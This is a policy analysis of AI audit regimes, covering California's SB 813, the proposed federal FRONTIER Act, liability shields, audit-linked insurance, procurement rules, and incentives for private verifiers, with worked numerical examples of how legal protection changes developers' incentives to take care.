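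GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law's final text. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" (verifiers). Applicants propose their own tests and methods. No company has to hire a verifier, and a company that fails its assessment faces no penalty under this law. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess a normal market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but need not report their findings about any company. The state can remove a verifier's designation for misrepresentation or a conflict of interest.

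A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime.

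Other states have moved cautiously. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would originally have written verifiers into the state's code. The version the governor signed in April only requires a legislative commission to study them, as Fathom (2026) acknowledges. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme, also with Fathom's support.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are complying with the law. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as enacted by August. California and New York dropped similar requirements from their own frontier laws.

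### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing in Congress to a regulatory market. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license verifiers and could revoke their licences.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two levels of outside checking in the bill. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier's judgement matters more than the audit, because a company can fully comply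 with a weak framework.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require a verifier to report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Violating a suspension order could cost up to $10 million a day. The White House accord does not give anyone a comparable power.

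Verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard would let developers omit safeguards that are worth their cost. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The developer would not have to add a $1 billion safeguard, even if it halved the risk and so saved $5 billion on average.

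The fines for very large developers cover failing to hire a verifier, withholding access and misleading the government, but not declining a correction that the verifier recommends. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory, so much would depend on who held the office. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill meaningful progress but argues that oversight will start too late unless developers keep records as events happen and verification is truly independent.

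The bill is unlikely to pass this year. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

### What legal protection does to the incentive for care

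SB 813 originally rewarded certification with nearly complete protection from claims for injury or property damage. This covered anyone who developed or used a certified product, unless they caused the harm intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have won damages from the company or the software's developer.

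In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took due care until the victim produces evidence to the contrary. The signed law gives developers even less protection, making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so this clause may change little.

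An example shows why the strength of the protection matters. Suppose a developer sells software that steers vehicles in the retailer's warehouse. There is a 20% chance that it contains a serious fault, and a fault that reaches the warehouse causes £10 million of harm. Extra care costs the developer £300,000 and halves the chance of a fault to 10%. An audit catches half of serious faults, which the developer then repairs. Extra care saves the developer money only if:

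cost of care < s × m × (p₀ − p₁) × H

Here s is the share of the harm the developer must pay for, m is the share of faults the audit misses, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a fault without and with extra care, and H is the harm. After an audit, the right-hand side is s × £500,000, so care is worthwhile only if the developer pays for more than 60% of the harm. The table assumes a different share for each kind of protection.

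| Legal effect of the audit | Share of harm the developer pays | Expected liability without extra care | Expected liability with extra care | Does care save money? | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100% | £2 million | £1 million | Yes | £1 million |
| Evidence of care | 80% | £800,000 | £400,000 | Yes | £500,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 40% | £400,000 | £200,000 | No | £1 million |
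| Full shield | 0% | £0 | £0 | No | £1 million |

With a full shield, the audit removes half the faults, but the developer stops taking the extra care that would have halved the number again. The expected harm is the same as with no audit, and the victims now bear all of it. The presumption has the same effect here only because the example assumes it defeats most claims. SB 813's version might have been easier to overcome, since a victim needed only to produce contrary evidence that the court accepted.

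The example also assumes that the developer pays for accidents that happen despite proper care. If courts could reliably identify careful developers and excuse them from paying, care would save money as long as careless developers paid for more than 30% of the harm.

Supporters of a shield can reply that the auditor should check for care as well as faults. Suppose the auditor refuses to certify half of careless developers, who then face full liability of £1 million on average. Carelessness then has an expected cost of £500,000, compared with £300,000 for care, so the shield encourages care. But if refused developers can try a second auditor, only a quarter of careless developers end up without a certificate. The expected cost of carelessness falls to £250,000, making it cheaper than care. A shield therefore needs strict auditors and a rule that stops developers from switching auditors to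 find a lenient one.

The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers instead. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would risk bankruptcy to assess a frontier model. But this protection would also cover careless verifiers, leaving the loss of their licence as the main deterrent. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower safe harbours that protect only auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, and that avoid leaving victims with nobody to sue.

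### Insurers that ask for an audit

Insurance can turn a developer's liability into a yearly premium. In the example, when the audit counts only as evidence, an insurer expects to pay £800,000 for a careless developer and £400,000 for a careful one. It could offer a discount of up to £400,000 for proof of care, which is more than the care costs. If the audit instead fully shields the developer from claims, the insurer expects to pay nothing and has no reason to offer a discount. A government that wants insurers to police AI companies should therefore be wary of giving those companies such a shield.

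Early insurance products link cover to testing. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a tool before the insurers cover it, and they pay out only if the tool's performance falls below that initial level. This gives the insurer a reason to test properly, but the cover would not pay out for a CV screener that had discriminated from the start, because its performance would not have declined.

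Other insurers have tried to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

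An insurance exclusion for AI risks could push a company towards a specialist insurer that insists on an audit, or leave it uninsured and unable to pay its victims' claims. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to them to hold explicit cover for AI risks.

### Audits as a condition of sale

A government can also use its power as a customer. A city that bought the CV screener could insist on an independent test showing an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for every combination of sex and ethnicity. It would need no new regulator, and a provider that failed to comply would lose the contract. The retailer's applicants might benefit too, because the provider would probably rather fix the product for all its customers than maintain two versions.

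The American government already does this for security. Cloud services generally need authorisation through a programme called FedRAMP before federal agencies can use them, and an independent assessor normally tests their security first. In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising AI services such as chatbots for federal workers. The assessors check whether a service protects the government's data, not whether its answers are accurate or fair.

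Federal buyers mostly rely on suppliers' own (first-party) claims about how their models behave. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. This guidance also shows that a government can use procurement to pursue its own political aims, whether or not they make AI safer.

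Brundage and colleagues want contracts to require frontier AI audits, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. States could do this even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop them from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers but would not change their purchasing rules. However, procurement rules do not affect companies that do not sell to the government, and an agency that urgently wants a product may be tempted to waive the audit.

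### Can the state keep its verifiers honest?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that private certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom defends "a competitive market of independent verifiers", arguing that they would be accountable for real-world results. The FRONTIER Act tries to create this accountability. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored.

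The threat of losing its licence works best on a verifier with several clients, because being lenient with one would put all its contracts at risk. A verifier with a single client has less to lose, because it might lose that client anyway by being strict. The threat is also less believable if only two or three verifiers exist, since revoking one licence could leave a developer unable to obtain the assessment the law requires. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

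Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, as they may under SB 813. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed paying evaluators from government or pooled funds, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Gujarat experiment, which paid pollution auditors from a central pool, supports this proposal more than it supports simply banning fees that depend on the result.

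Another objection is that a state unable to regulate AI will also be unable to supervise its verifiers. California legislators heard this objection about the Attorney General's office, and New York City's enforcement of its hiring law supports it to some extent. The best reply is that supervising verifiers takes less work than regulating AI directly. If five verifiers assess 200 hiring tools a year, officials could repeat 20 of the assessments and learn a good deal about each verifier. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a repeat assessment at any time and consult panels of experts.

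Licensing reduces the number of experts a government needs, but the government still needs some of its own who can tell a good assessment from a bad one and decide who is right when two verifiers disagree. If it cannot hire even a few, it will depend on advice from the companies and verifiers it is supposed to supervise. SB 813's working groups, for example, must include engineers from competing AI companies.

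Compulsory checks also cost small companies proportionately more. A £30,000 audit takes 6% of annual revenue for a provider that earns £500,000, and 0.06% for one that earns £50 million. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by exempting smaller developers from its audits. That makes sense for catastrophic risks if only the largest developers can create them, but a tiny company's CV screener can reject thousands of people unfairly. For hiring tools, a threshold based on the number of applicants would reflect the potential harm better than one based on revenue.

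Governments can also save companies from paying for the same audit twice. SB 813 requires the state agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar rules elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would go further and override state laws on frontier AI, including Illinois's audit requirements. Developers would face one set of rules instead of several, but if the federal government enforced those rules weakly, states could not add stricter audits.

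The designs divide the work as follows.

| Design | Who sets the criteria? | Who pays? | Who sees the results? | Who can impose a sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The government sets outcomes and private regulators write the rules | The regulated companies | The private regulator, and the government when it evaluates that regulator | The private regulator can penalise companies, and the government can revoke its licence |
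| California's SB 813 | Verifiers propose methods, and a state agency decides who qualifies | The company, if it chooses an assessment | Whoever the contract allows, and a court if there is a lawsuit | The agency can remove a verifier's designation, and courts can award damages for harm |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Congress sets the aim, the Under Secretary sets minimum rules and verifiers choose methods | The developer | The government and the developer, with a redacted version for the public | Courts can fine developers, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model and the Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's licence |
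| Audit-linked insurance | The insurer | The insured company | The insurer and its client | The insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover |
| Public procurement | The government buyer | The supplier, which may pass the cost on to taxpayers | The buyer, and the public if the contract requires it | The buyer can refuse or end the contract |
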